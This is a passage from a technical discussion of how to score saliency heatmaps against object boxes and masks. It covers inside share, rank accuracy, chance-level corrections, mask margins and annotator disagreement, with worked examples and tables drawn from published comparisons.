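| FCOS | Grad-CAM | 26.7 / 22.5 | 20.7 / 15.0 | 0.72 |
| FCOS | D-RISE | 82.6 / 68.0 | 17.4 / 12.0 | 0.69 |
| FCOS | ODAM | 91.9 / 82.6 | 73.1 / 57.1 | 0.78 |
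| DETR | D-RISE | 88.9 / 76.9 | 13.0 / 7.9 | 0.61 |
| DETR | SSGrad-CAM | 61.8 / 49.0 | 31.4 / 22.4 | 0.71 |
| DETR | ODAM | 60.2 / 45.5 | 31.5 / 21.5 | 0.68 |
| DETR | SSGrad-CAM++ | 72.1 / 58.5 | 32.0 / 22.0 | 0.69 |
| DETR | VX-CODE (patch deletion) | 96.5 / 95.3 | 64.4 / 44.3 | 0.69 |

Between a fifth and two fifths of the energy inside the boxes falls on background. For a uniform heatmap, the last column would equal the objects' total area divided by the boxes' total area. D-RISE's heatmaps have a nearly constant background and the lowest value in that column for both detectors, so the objects probably fill somewhat less than 60 to 70% of the boxes' area in these samples.

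Switching between boxes and masks doesn't affect the broad ranking. ODAM is far ahead of D-RISE on FCOS either way, although its lead shrinks from 55.7 points to 45.1. Methods with similar scores can change order, however. On DETR, SSGrad-CAM has the lowest box share of the three gradient-based detector methods and the highest mask share. All three are within a point of one another both times, so the change of order may be chance, but it also means that a box-based lead of half a point is very weak evidence that one method is better.

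VX-CODE's peak is almost always on the object, and its pointing accuracy falls by only 1.2 points when masks replace boxes, but its inside share falls by 20 points. The method's patches may be part of the reason. It uses a 16 by 16 grid for detections covering between 1% and 20% of the image, so a box that takes up 2% of the image has the area of about five patches. Patches on the object's outline include some background.

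The choice of model can affect the score more than the choice of annotation. ODAM's box share is 73.1% on FCOS and 31.5% on DETR, though the two studies also selected detections differently. *ODAM* notes that DETR lacks the layers that provide the method's activation maps in other detectors, so the method has to use the last layers of the underlying ResNet-50.

### Edges and tight masks

A mask leaves out the corners of the box, but the score then depends on exactly where the mask's outline lies, especially for methods that highlight edges. For example, a square object of 20 by 20 pixels could have one heatmap that fills the square evenly and another with all its relevance on the square's outermost ring of 76 pixels. The table gives the inside share for each heatmap.

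| Mask | Filled heatmap | Outline heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted sideways by one pixel | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| One pixel smaller on every side | 0.81 | 0 |
| One pixel larger on every side | 1 | 1 |

A one-pixel shift is well within the error of hand-drawn masks and resizing. It lowers the outline heatmap's score by 26 points and the filled heatmap's by only five.

A network recognises an outline by the contrast between the object and the background, so relevance can reasonably fall on both sides of the edge. If the outline heatmap also covered the ring of 84 pixels just outside the square, its share with the exact mask would be 76/160 = 0.475. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) raises a related objection to the pointing game, which can give zero to explanations that mark an object's border. The paper instead counts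 a hit when at least half of the explanation lies inside the annotation. The two-sided outline would narrowly fail that test.

A small margin around the mask solves most of this. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses test images of geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, and extends each mask by a contour, three pixels wide by default, so that relevance on the edges counts as inside. Raatikainen and Rahtu use four pixels for the same reason. However, a three-pixel margin increases the area of the 20 by 20 square by 69%, so it also includes relevance unrelated to the edge. The margin should be no wider than the annotation error and the edge response require, and it must be the same for every method.

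### Which objects the mask includes

For the simple questions in CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues scored each heatmap with two masks, one of the object the question asks about and one of every object in the scene. The first averages 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, and the second averages 2,654.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target / all objects | Rank accuracy, target / all objects |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
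| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.97 | 0.53 / 0.72 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 / 0.32 | 0.17 / 0.39 |

Mass accuracy rises for every method when the mask widens from the target to all objects, because the wide mask contains the narrow one. But relevance propagation leads integrated gradients by 0.14 with the narrow mask and trails it by 0.01 with the wide one. The difference between a method's two scores is the share of its relevance on other objects. On average, integrated gradients puts 71% of its relevance on the target, 26% on other objects and 3% on the background. For relevance propagation, the figures are 85%, 11% and 4%. Because both methods put so little relevance on the background, the wide mask gives them nearly equal scores and hides the main difference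 between them, which is how much relevance they put on the wrong objects.

With the wide mask, SmoothGrad's rank accuracy falls from 0.49 to 0.34. K is about six times as large, so the score depends on thousands of weaker pixels. SmoothGrad's few hundred strongest pixels are often on the target, but the next two thousand are evidently scattered over the background. Three of the other ten methods also score lower. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy more than doubles, probably because its large blob often lands on some other object when it misses a small target.

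For the complex questions, the choice of mask is less clear. CLEVR represents each question as a program of simple steps, such as selecting the metal objects or finding everything of the same size. Arras and colleagues used the sets of objects that these steps return to define three masks, in addition to the one with all objects:

- The "unique" mask contains only objects that the program has to single out.
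- The "unique first-non-empty" mask adds the last set of objects that the program finds before producing its answer.
- The "union" mask contains every object that any step returns, apart from the first step, which returns the whole scene.

In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, narrows them to a small brown sphere, and then selects the other objects of that size. The unique mask contains only the sphere. The next mask adds the three other small objects, and the union mask also includes a large shiny cylinder, which the program selected only while narrowing down to the sphere.

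| Mask | Mean number of objects | Mean pixels | Mass accuracy, LRP / integrated gradients | Rank accuracy, LRP / integrated gradients / SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 2.0 | 837 | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.33 |
| Unique first-non-empty | 2.5 | 1,042 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.51 / 0.34 |
| Union | 4.8 | 1,958 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.70 / 0.65 / 0.35 |
| All objects | 6.5 | 2,650 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.35 |

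The gap in mass accuracy between the two leading methods shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04 and then reverses. SmoothGrad's rank accuracy doesn't fall this time, so a wider mask doesn't always lower it. The rows aren't perfectly comparable because about a tenth of the complex questions have no unique object, and so no unique mask.

Arras and colleagues concluded that the order of the methods stays largely the same across masks. This is true of the full list, but in a comparison of only relevance propagation and integrated gradients, either could score higher depending on the mask. The narrowest mask that the task justifies is the more demanding test, and a second, wider mask shows whether misplaced relevance is on other objects or on the background. Part of the rise in score with the wider mask comes from its larger area alone, which needs a separate correction.

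They also acknowledge that their masks leave out shadows. The network might use an object's shadow to recognise its shape, and a correct heatmap would then lose points for highlighting the shadow. Resizing, by contrast, makes the masks slightly too large. They shrank each mask in the same way as the images, which blurs its outline, and then counted every pixel above zero as part of the object. On a disc of 189 pixels, the average size of the small targets, a border half a pixel wide accounts for about an eighth of the area.

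### Several instances and overlapping objects

A classifier's score for "zebra" depends on every zebra in the picture, so the annotation should normally be the union of all their boxes or masks. In ImageNet's localisation data, all the boxes in an image belong to the same class, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) fills them in at full resolution, then downsamples the result to the classifier's coarser grid. *Extremal Contours* (2025), which reports relevance mass and rank accuracy on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO images, merges each image's annotations "into a single mask or bounding box".

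A merged box can mean either the union of the objects' boxes or the smallest single box around all the objects. Suppose a 100 by 100 image has one bird in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, each in a box of 20 by 20 pixels. The union covers 800 pixels, or 8% of the image. The smallest single box around both birds is the whole image, so every heatmap scores 1. Evaluators should use the union and say so.

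Code for the union of several boxes should count each pixel only once. If two overlapping boxes each contain 60% of the relevance and their overlap contains 30%, the union contains 90%. Adding the two boxes' shares gives 120% because it counts the overlap twice.

For an object detector, each heatmap explains one detection, so the annotation should cover only that object. This choice penalizes methods that explain the class as a whole. Grad-CAM, for example, highlights all the people in a picture for each person detected. If three people of equal size share the relevance equally, each person's mask can hold at most a third of it, even when all of it falls on people. *ODAM* reports average box shares of 9.7% for Grad-CAM and 79.5% for ODAM on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded street scenes and other gatherings. The low score shows that Grad-CAM does not separate individuals, but it is not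 evidence that Grad-CAM is bad at finding people.

Overlapping objects are another reason to prefer masks. The box around a horse usually contains much of its rider's legs, so any energy a "horse" heatmap puts there counts as correct. Masks normally assign each visible pixel to one object. *ODAM* found that heatmaps in crowds can leak onto overlapping neighbours, and box scores miss some of this leakage.

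### Part of an object or all of it

*What You See is What You Classify* (2022) points out that a classifier may need only a person's face, in which case the explanation should cover only the face. With a mask of the whole person, rank accuracy would penalise such a heatmap but the inside share would not. But if the annotator masks only the face, and the model also uses the person's clothes, a correct heatmap would get a low inside share because the annotator wrongly assumed the model used only the face.

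Annotating the whole object is therefore safer for the inside share, unless the evaluation is about one part, such as whether a bird classifier uses the beak. For rank accuracy, no annotation is safe without some knowledge of what the model uses.

Cropping can also remove part or all of an object near the edge of a photograph, since ImageNet classifiers often receive only the central square. *Playing the network backward* (2026) excludes images whose mask lies entirely outside the crop, because their scores are undefined. This removed one image and left 565. If only a thin sliver of the mask remains, the scores are still defined but the image makes a poor test, so it is sensible to set a minimum mask size in advance.

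### Several lesions in one scan

A chest X-ray can show several signs of tuberculosis, each with its own box. The developers of mednet, the Idiap research institute's medical-imaging software package, originally compared these boxes with a single detected box, drawn around the largest connected region of the heatmap. They scored the match with intersection over union and a related measure that divides the overlap by the detected area. In a discussion titled *Saliency map interpretability via IoU and IoDA use a single bounding box*, one developer asked whether this biased the results when a scan had several annotated boxes. The other agreed that it did not represent the whole picture, but said that using as many heatmap regions as there were boxes might have added noise. That developer had therefore moved to "proportional energy", which needs no detected boxes.

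Proportional energy is the share of a heatmap's energy that falls inside the boxes. Idiap's current code, *Source code for mednet.engine.classify.saliency.interpretability*, merges all the boxes into one mask to compute it. The code also computes the "average saliency focus", which Idiap's *Saliency Generation and Analysis (classification)* defines as the relevance inside the boxes divided by their area. This score ignores everything outside the boxes, so a heatmap with the maximum value of 1 at every pixel gets a perfect focus. The score is therefore useful only alongside proportional energy.

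Even with merged boxes, the share does not measure recall, so a heatmap that highlights only one of three lesions can still score 1. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) adds a coverage score, the fraction of annotated boxes in which the heatmap highlights at least part of the box, which is 1/3 in this example. A heatmap that highlights the whole scan has a coverage of 1, but using coverage together with the inside share distinguishes a heatmap that highlights all the lesions from one that highlights only the most obvious. A large lesion can also dominate the merged mask, so if missing a small lesion would matter clinically, the evaluator should also report the relevance in each box.

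### When annotators disagree

Experts can draw quite different outlines around the same finding. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) assembled 2,394 close-up skin images with two to five masks each, drawn by 15 annotators. It measures agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. Only 818 images, about a third, had an average Dice score above 0.90. In 23 images the average was 0, meaning the annotators marked entirely different places.

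Disagreement between annotators limits how precisely we can interpret an inside share. When two masks have the same area and a Dice score of 0.90, a heatmap that fills one of them evenly scores 1 with that mask and 0.90 with the other. If the Dice score is the same but one mask lies inside the other, a heatmap that fills the larger mask evenly scores only 0.82 with the smaller one, while a heatmap that fills the smaller mask scores 1 with both. On images where masks differ this much, a difference of a few points between methods could come from the choice of annotator.

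When an object has masks from several annotators, the evaluator can score the heatmap with each mask and report the mean and range. Using the union of the masks instead would raise every share and reward heatmaps that spill over the object's edge. Images whose masks have no pixels in common need checking before they are used for scoring.

Most datasets have only one annotation per object, but an evaluator can still test how much its exact outline matters. *Structure-measure* (2017) tested this for scores that compare maps of an image's foreground with hand-drawn masks. It altered the masks' boundaries slightly and measured how much each score's ranking of the maps changed. A good score should keep the same order when the original and altered masks are almost identical. A changed order was not always a fault, though, because some alterations also changed the mask's structure.

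An evaluator can test how much heatmap scores depend on the exact mask boundary by growing and shrinking every mask by one pixel and then by three, shifting it by one pixel in each direction, and recomputing the scores. Shrinking can erase thin parts such as legs and handlebars, so those cases need checking by eye. If a one-pixel change reverses the order of two methods, the annotations are not accurate enough to rank them.

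## Correcting for the size of the object

The share of a heatmap's relevance that falls on an object depends partly on how much of the image the object fills. A heatmap with the same value everywhere gets an inside share of 0.8 when the object's box covers 80% of the image, and 0.02 when it covers 2%. An average over many images therefore reflects object size as well as heatmap quality, so a score of 0.6 can be excellent on a collection of small objects but barely above chance on a collection of large ones.

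### The chance level

The chance level is the score expected of a heatmap that carries no information about location. For both the inside share and relevance rank accuracy, it equals the area fraction *a* = *K*/*N*, where *K* is the number of pixels in the annotation and *N* is the number in the image. A uniform heatmap has an inside share of *a* because its constant value cancels out.

For the rank score, if the pixels are in random order, each of the top *K* places holds an annotated pixel with probability *K*/*N*, so the expected number of hits is *K* × *K*/*N*. Dividing by *K* gives a chance level of *a* again. In the 10 by 10 example, this is 0.20 for the box and 0.12 for the mask.

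The scores of single random heatmaps scatter around this value. When every pixel is independent, the standard deviation of the rank score is about (1 − *a*)/√*N*, which is less than half a percentage point for a 224 by 224 heatmap. A class activation map with a 7 by 7 grid has at most 49 independent values. If an object covers 10 of the 49 cells, random cell values give a mean rank score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.11. A score of 0.30 on one such image is therefore no evidence that the heatmap located the object, although an average of 0.30 over hundreds of images would be.

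In the ImageNet test by Schulz and colleagues, with boxes under 33% of the image, random heatmaps scored 0.167. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that a uniform heatmap on ImageNet scores 0.128 for boxes up to 25% of the image and 0.260 for boxes up to 50%. Each score is about half the size limit, as it would be if box sizes were spread evenly below that limit.

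The table gives the main box scores from Schulz and colleagues' comparison, all computed as relevance rank accuracy.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Gradient | 0.259 | 0.276 |
| Occlusion, 14-by-14-pixel patches | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 |
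| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Relevance propagation (better of two versions) | not tested | 0.441 |
| Schulz and colleagues, noise fitted by a trained network | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Schulz and colleagues, noise fitted to each image | 0.620 | 0.593 |

On VGG-16, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM score within 0.003 of each other, all about 0.23 above chance. The best version of Schulz and colleagues' method scores 0.593, about 0.43 above chance. Without the chance score in the first row, a reader could see that 0.593 is higher than 0.399, but not that the gain over an uninformative heatmap is nearly twice as large.

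The baseline has to come from the images being scored. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report a score of 0.547 for a uniform heatmap on the complete ImageNet validation set. The flat dummy heatmap in the Opti-CAM comparison scored 0.285 on the same set. The two studies must differ in how they selected images, cropped them or calculated the score, so it isn't safe to reuse a baseline from another paper.

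The area fraction also ignores that objects tend to be in the middle of the frame, so a heatmap with a fixed central blob would score higher than the area fraction on most photographs.

### Leaving out large objects

The simplest remedy is to score only images with small objects. The size limit is half of the image in the Score-CAM paper, a third in Schulz and colleagues, and a quarter in the "difficult" subset of the pointing game. Filtering lowers the chance level but does not remove it, as the 0.167 shows. It also discards a lot of data. Schulz and colleagues kept 11,849 images, which is 24% of the ImageNet validation set.

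The choice of limit can change which method scores highest. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared versions of relevance propagation on the 50,000 validation images with VGG-16. Earlier work applied one propagation rule to the whole network. The newer "composite" versions use different rules in different layers. In the table, with α = 1, the rule in the convolutional layers passes relevance only through positive contributions, and with α = 2, it also counts negative contributions. A "flat" first layer spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. The first three numeric columns are inside shares, computed from positive relevance only.

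| Method | Boxes up to 25% | Boxes up to 50% | All boxes | Share-to-area ratio, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 0.397 | 0.534 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.347 | 0.489 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.312 | 0.485 | 0.710 | 1.64 |
| One rule throughout, α = 1 | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.699 | 1.61 |
| Basic proportional rule throughout | 0.236 | 0.389 | 0.632 | 1.35 |
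| Uniform heatmap | 0.128 | 0.260 | 0.547 | 1.00 |

With all boxes included, guided backpropagation is two points ahead of the composite version with α = 1. It is slightly behind when boxes are limited to 50% of the image, and 3.5 points behind when they are limited to 25%. Its overall lead comes entirely from objects that fill more than half of the image. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observe that all the methods approach a perfect score on such objects, so these images are a poor test of how well a method locates objects.

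### Dividing by the area fraction

A second remedy keeps every image and divides its inside share by its area fraction. This share-to-area ratio is the last column of the table. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write it as

$$\mu_w = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}} \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{tot}}$ are the positive relevance in the box and in the image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are their sizes in pixels. The second fraction is 1/*a*, so the formula is the inside share divided by the area fraction.

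The ratio also has a direct meaning. If $\bar R_{\text{in}}$ is the mean relevance per pixel inside the annotation and $\bar R$ is the mean over the whole image, the inside share is $K\bar R_{\text{in}}/(N\bar R)$. Dividing this by *K*/*N* leaves

$$\text{share-to-area ratio} = \frac{\bar R_{\text{in}}}{\bar R}$$

A ratio of 2 means the average pixel on the object has twice the relevance of the average pixel in the image. The chance level is 1 for every object size.

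The highest possible ratio depends on the size of the object. A perfect heatmap has a share of 1, so its ratio is 1/*a*, which is 2 for a box covering half the image and 100 for a box covering 1%. Images with small objects can therefore dominate an average. Suppose nine images have boxes that cover half the image and a tenth image has a box that covers 1%. Method A is perfect on the nine large objects and has a share of 0.3 on the small one, so its ratios are nine 2s and a 30, which average 4.8. Method B is at chance on the nine large objects and has a share of 0.5 on the small one, so its ratios are nine 1s and a 50, which average 5.9. Method B gets the higher average despite being at chance on 90% of the images.

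Kohlbrenner and colleagues intended small objects to count for more, arguing that they are harder to locate. Whether they should count for this much depends on the application. The median ratio is a safer summary if the evaluator has no reason to favour small objects. In the example, the median is 2 for method A and 1 for method B.

Because of the uneven weighting, readers cannot calculate the mean ratio from a paper's average share and average area fraction. For the best method in the table, dividing the averages gives 0.714/0.547 = 1.31, while the mean of the individual ratios is 1.90.

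The maximum ratio depends on the size of the object, which also makes ratios hard to compare across datasets. The same version of relevance propagation had a mean ratio of 2.72 on PASCAL VOC 2007 with CaffeNet, a smaller network, and 1.90 on ImageNet with VGG-16, but its mean share was lower on PASCAL VOC, at 0.532 compared with 0.714. Boxes cover 32% of the image on average in PASCAL VOC and 55% in ImageNet, so ratios can go higher on PASCAL VOC even if the heatmaps are no better.

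### Subtracting the chance level

The chance-corrected share measures how far a heatmap has moved from the chance level towards a perfect score:

$$\text{chance-corrected share} = \frac{s - a}{1 - a}$$

where *s* is the inside share. Chance is 0 and a perfect heatmap scores 1, whatever the size of the object. The score is negative when the object has less relevance than its area would give it by chance.

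This measure depends on the relevance outside the annotation. Since 1 − *s* is the share of relevance outside and 1 − *a* is the share of pixels outside, and since $(s-a)/(1-a) = 1 - (1-s)/(1-a)$,

$$\text{chance-corrected share} = 1 - \frac{\bar R_{\text{out}}}{\bar R}$$

where $\bar R_{\text{out}}$ is the mean relevance per pixel outside the annotation. A value of 0.4 means that the average outside pixel has 60% of the relevance of the average pixel in the image.

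The two corrections can disagree even on one heatmap. In the 10 by 10 example, the mean relevance over the whole image is 0.84.

| Annotation | Mean inside | Mean outside | Inside share | Share-to-area ratio | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.524 | 2.62 | 0.405 |
| Mask | 3 | 0.545 | 0.429 | 3.57 | 0.351 |

The ratio is higher for the mask because the object's pixels are brighter than the average pixel in the box. The chance-corrected share is higher for the box because it includes eight moderately bright background pixels that the mask excludes. The ratio suits questions about how strongly the heatmap highlights the object, and the chance-corrected share suits questions about how much of the heatmap's energy falls outside it.

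Neither correction can change which of two methods scores higher on the same image with the same annotation, because each applies the same increasing linear formula to both scores. The order can change only in an average over several images, where the corrections act as weights. The ratio multiplies the difference between two methods on an image by 1/*a*, and the chance-corrected share multiplies it by 1/(1 − *a*).

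| Area fraction | Weight in the ratio | Weight in the chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 |

The chance-corrected share gives the most weight to images where the object fills almost the whole picture, which are the least informative. With a box that covers 90% of the image, a share of 0.92 becomes 0.2 and a share of 0.88 becomes −0.2. Leaving out the very largest objects is therefore sensible even with this correction. The correction would not remove guided backpropagation's lead over the composite method with α = 1, and would probably widen it, because that lead comes from large boxes.

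The same formula works for relevance rank accuracy, with the rank score in place of *s*. The result is identical to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance, with the annotation and the set of top *K* pixels as the two raters. The correction is especially helpful for large objects because their uncorrected rank score cannot get close to 0. If an object covers 80% of the image, the top 80% of the pixels must include at least three quarters of it, so even a heatmap that ranks every background pixel above every object pixel scores 0.75.

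### Measuring skill against a reference heatmap

Weather forecasters often report skill, which is a forecast's improvement over a simple reference as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{reference score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{reference score}}$$

Bommer and colleagues applied this idea to explanation methods for climate data, using a random map as the reference. A random map's expected inside share is the area fraction, and a perfect score is 1, so skill on a single image is the same as the chance-corrected share.

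The result differs if the evaluator averages over images before correcting for chance. Suppose one image has an area fraction of 0.1 and a share of 0.55, and another has an area fraction of 0.9 and a share of 0.9. Their chance-corrected shares are 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The average share is 0.725 and the average area fraction is 0.5, so the chance-corrected share computed from the averages is 0.225/0.5 = 0.45. Averaging first gives every image the same weight and prevents the largest objects from dominating, but it no longer shows how the method does on a typical image. A paper should say which order it used.

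A reference heatmap also works when there is no formula for the chance level, as in the pointing game with a 15-pixel margin. The evaluator can score random heatmaps with the same code and use their average as the chance level. The random heatmaps should go through the same preparation as the real ones, including the enlargement of coarse grids, so that their scores vary by a realistic amount.

A non-random reference can also be used. A fixed central blob would show how much better a method does than simply assuming that the photographer centred the subject. Each heatmap can also be scored with the annotation of a different image from the same collection. This is useful for chest X-rays, where the lungs are always in roughly the same place. A method that highlights the same part of every scan may score well above the area fraction, but its score will be about the same with another patient's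 mask.

### Giving every image the same area

Another option is to make the area fraction the same for every image, as the grid pointing game does. It arranges several images of different classes in a grid, feeds the whole grid to the network and computes a heatmap for one of the classes. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) defines the score as the positive relevance in the correct cell divided by the positive relevance in the whole grid. Despite the game's name, this is the inside share with the cell as the annotation, not a test of where the heatmap peaks. In a grid of *n* by *n* images, a uniform heatmap scores 1/*n*², or 0.25 for the 2 by 2 grids used in the paper.

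Since the chance level is always 0.25, each correction uses the same formula for every grid. The share-to-area ratio is four times the score, and the chance-corrected share is (score − 0.25)/0.75. The raw average and both corrected averages always rank methods in the same order. The test also needs no boxes or masks, so it can use any collection of labelled images.

In the grid pointing game, however, the annotated region is a whole photograph, including its background, so a heatmap for "husky" that highlights only the snow around the dog gets a perfect score. The game therefore tests whether a heatmap separates the evidence for one class from the contents of the other images, which is a different and easier task than separating an object from its surroundings.

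Relevance in the wrong cell may also correctly reflect evidence that the network used. To reduce this problem, Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. But in one of their grids, two cells showed different breeds of dog, and the features of one dog influenced the score for the other breed. A heatmap that marks both dogs would lose points even though it is faithful to the network.

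They solved this with a second test, DiFull, which processes each image in the grid separately and gives each its own classification layers, so the other cells cannot influence its class score. Any relevance outside the correct cell is then an error of the explanation method. They also put images of the same class in two opposite corners. Only one could affect the score being explained, but Grad-CAM marked both because it averages gradients over the whole activation map before weighting it. Gradient methods were almost perfect, since the gradient for a disconnected image is exactly zero.

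On the ordinary grid, most of the gradient methods did poorly when used to explain the network down to the input pixels. Their positive relevance was nearly as likely to be outside the correct cell as inside it. This suggests that the near-perfect DiFull scores come from the disconnected layers and would not carry over to a normal network. DiFull is the better test of whether a method assigns relevance to pixels that cannot affect the output, while the ordinary grid is closer to how people use heatmaps.

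Blurring helped some methods on the ordinary grid. After smoothing with a 257-pixel kernel, integrated gradients at the input outscored Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer on VGG19. This blur has a standard deviation of 64 pixels, which is small enough for grid cells 224 pixels wide. The same blur would spread the relevance far beyond most objects in an ordinary photograph, so a setting that does well on grids may do badly with boxes.

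### Three collections with very different masks

Cedro and Chlebus's study of model size shows how much the chance level matters when mask size differs between collections. For each collection, they scored heatmaps on 200 random test images of 224 by 224 pixels, and repeated this for three training runs. The masks mark the animal in the pet photographs, COVID-19 infection in one set of chest X-rays, and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in the other.

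Applying five methods to 11 networks gives 55 average rank scores per collection. The paper reports no chance-corrected values, so the last three columns of the table are calculated from its published averages. The calculations assume that the test images have the same average mask area as the whole collection.

| Collection | Mean mask area | Rank accuracy, lowest to highest | Mean of the 55 scores | Mean ÷ area fraction | Chance-corrected mean |
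|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 0.293 to 0.458 | 0.346 | 1.17 | 0.070 |
| COVID-19 | 18.1% | 0.195 to 0.377 | 0.258 | 1.42 | 0.094 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.4% | 0.009 to 0.033 | 0.021 | 1.47 | 0.007 |

Cedro and Chlebus write that the pet photographs had the best explanation scores of the three collections, which is true for the uncorrected rank accuracy. Subtracting chance puts the COVID-19 scans slightly ahead, and dividing by the area fraction puts the pets last. The pets' larger masks account for most of their uncorrected lead of nearly nine points over the COVID-19 scans.

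Many of the scores are close to chance. On the pet photographs, 51 of the 55 are within 0.08 of the chance level of 0.297. The other four are higher, and all are Grad-CAM scores. The highest, 0.458, comes from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of cat and dog. On the COVID-19 scans, integrated gradients averages 0.219 over the 11 networks, against a chance level of 0.181. Feature permutation, which shuffles image patches between scans and measures the effect on the predictions, averages 0.316.

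The correction doesn't change the comparison of network sizes within a collection, because all the networks are scored against the same masks, but it does affect how much that comparison can show. Of 90 tests of the effect of network size, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest network had the highest score in 11. The differences were mostly negligible or small. If most of the heatmaps barely beat a random ordering, there is little room for a larger network to do better or worse, so the result is weak evidence about networks whose heatmaps do locate the object.

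The chance level also matters for Cedro and Chlebus's second score, Dual-Polarity Precision. For methods with only positive values, such as Grad-CAM, this score is half the inside share. They give a baseline of 0 for these methods, which is the lowest possible score, but a uniform positive heatmap has an inside share of *a*, so it scores *a*/2.

| Collection | Grad-CAM's Dual-Polarity Precision | Half the mean area fraction |
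|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.155 to 0.225 | 0.148 |
| COVID-19 | 0.097 to 0.149 | 0.090 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.007 to 0.010 | 0.007 |

Cedro and Chlebus describe Grad-CAM's scores on the pets as clearly higher than the baseline of 0. The lowest of these scores is almost exactly at the chance baseline of 0.148. Doubling the highest gives an inside share of 0.45, or 0.22 after correcting for chance. On the pneumothorax scans, none of the 11 networks has a Grad-CAM score more than 0.003 above chance.

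### Objects smaller than a heatmap cell

Chance correction still sets the top of the scale at 1, which a coarse heatmap may not be able to reach on a small object. The average pneumothorax mask has 709 pixels, fewer than the 1,024 that one cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers. If a lesion of that size lies entirely within one cell, and the heatmap is uniform over that cell and zero elsewhere, the inside share is 709/1,024 = 0.69. The expected rank accuracy is also 0.69 if ties are broken at random.

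Bilinear interpolation lowers the inside share further, to about 0.43 for a square lesion of 709 pixels in the middle of the cell. The rank accuracy can then be higher than 0.69, because the interpolated values are highest at the centre of the cell, where the lesion is.

When a heatmap is enlarged by copying each cell's value to all its pixels, the inside share cannot exceed the largest fraction of any one cell that the annotation covers. This limit is easy to calculate for each image. It is particularly low for thin lesions, such as a pneumothorax, which often looks like a narrow band along the edge of the lung. An upright band 10 pixels wide covers at most 320 of the 1,024 pixels in a cell, so the share cannot exceed about 0.31, however long the band is.

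An evaluator can replace the perfect score in the skill formula with this limit. A share of 0.30 for a compact 709-pixel lesion then gives a score of (0.30 − 0.014)/(0.69 − 0.014) = 0.42, which means it is 42% of the way from chance to the best the grid allows. Without the adjustment, the score is 0.29. The adjusted score is fairer to a method that must use a coarse grid, but the unadjusted score is more relevant to a doctor trying to locate the lesion, because the doctor sees the same blurred heatmap whatever caused the blur.

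Coarse grids cannot explain all of the low pneumothorax scores. Doubling Grad-CAM's Dual-Polarity Precision gives inside shares of 0.014 to 0.020, far below the limit for most lesions. Feature permutation uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the area of a cell in a 7 by 7 grid, but its rank accuracy was only 0.009 to 0.022. Gradient methods give every pixel its own value and did little better, with a maximum of 0.033.

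Arras and colleagues scored the simple CLEVR-XAI questions again using only target objects of at least 1,000 pixels. They wanted to exclude small objects and large ones partly hidden behind others, because questions about these are harder to answer.

| Method | Mass accuracy, all / large targets | Rank accuracy, all / large targets |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
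| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.17 / 0.55 |

Every score rises, but by very different amounts. Plain gradients go from fifth to second on mass accuracy. A ranking of methods on small objects may therefore not apply to large ones, even when the network and the type of image stay the same.

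An average target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels and a large one covers at least 1,000, so the chance level rises from 0.026 to at least 0.061. This increase accounts for only a small part of Grad-CAM's 0.20 gain in mass accuracy. The coarse grid probably matters more, because an average target is little larger than one grid cell, while a large target has the area of about three or more.

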